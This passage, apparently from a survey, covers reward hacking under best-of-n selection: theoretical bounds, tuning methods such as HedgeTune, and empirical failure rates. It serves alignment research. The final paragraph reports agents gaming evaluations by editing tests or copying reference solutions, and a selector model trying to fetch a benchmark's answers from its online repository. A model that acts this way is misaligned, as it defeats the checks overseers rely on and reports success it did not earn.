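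Theoretical comparisons mostly favour soft best-of-n over ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on regret for ordinary best-of-n that grows with the reward model's largest error on any answer. Its bound for the soft version is tighter when selection exploits such errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, in its model, the average amount by which the reward overstates the chosen answer's quality grows without limit under best-of-n but settles at a finite value under a related soft rule.

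Developers still have to choose n or λ. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to find the value at which further selection stops raising the true reward. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers, averaging μ + 1, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For evenly spread scores, its largest probability ratio is μ + 1, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for its average score.

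In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on the judgements of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When best-of-n eventually lost true reward, a well-chosen n or λ avoided the loss. In runs where the proxy was always at odds with the true reward, imitating γ was best. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with 25% label noise, in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16.

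HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 92% at n = 5, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000, so the expected reward turns twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*. They show that the expected true reward cannot turn more often as n grows than true reward does as score percentile rises. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if true reward has a single peak across score percentiles.

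Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) try to set the degree of caution without using true rewards. For each prompt, their method uses the highest scores to estimate how densely answers cluster near the maximum. It then applies a rule intermediate between soft best-of-n and Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, and is more cautious when many answers score near the maximum. In tests with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost true reward, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak true reward than the pessimistic rule and did not decline afterwards. But the distribution of scores does not necessarily show where the scores are wrong, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 draws.

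Other methods change the score or the base model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain, which leaves the cap of n in place. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and adjusts how varied the language model's answers are. The cap then applies relative to the adjusted model, which may make some answers far more probable than the original model did.

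### How often does best-of-n go wrong?

Gui and colleagues looked for failures in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, including one of 340 billion parameters, selection reduced accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 points in total.

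They then chose a limit on n using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit raised average accuracy over best-of-32 by 0.9 points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. Soft selection did almost as well, with gains of 0.7 and 9.2 points. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without true rewards, was worse than chance at predicting where a limit would help. This casts some doubt on methods that rely on scores alone, although Gui and colleagues did not have the data to test Best-of-Tails.

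Tests like these cannot rule out failures at a larger n. If a reward model is wrong only about the top fraction δ of answers, the effect on best-of-n is at most nδ times the range of true rewards. An error confined to the top 0.01% therefore changes the result at n = 32 by at most about 0.3% of that range, but it can dominate the result at n = 100,000.

The caps multiply when an agent makes successive decisions, but *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found little reward hacking when a second model chose among candidate actions at every turn. A judge classified only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as reward hacking, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, and the rate did not rise significantly under selection. In one task, however, the second model selected an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online code repository, on the grounds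 that the code probably defined the expected answer.
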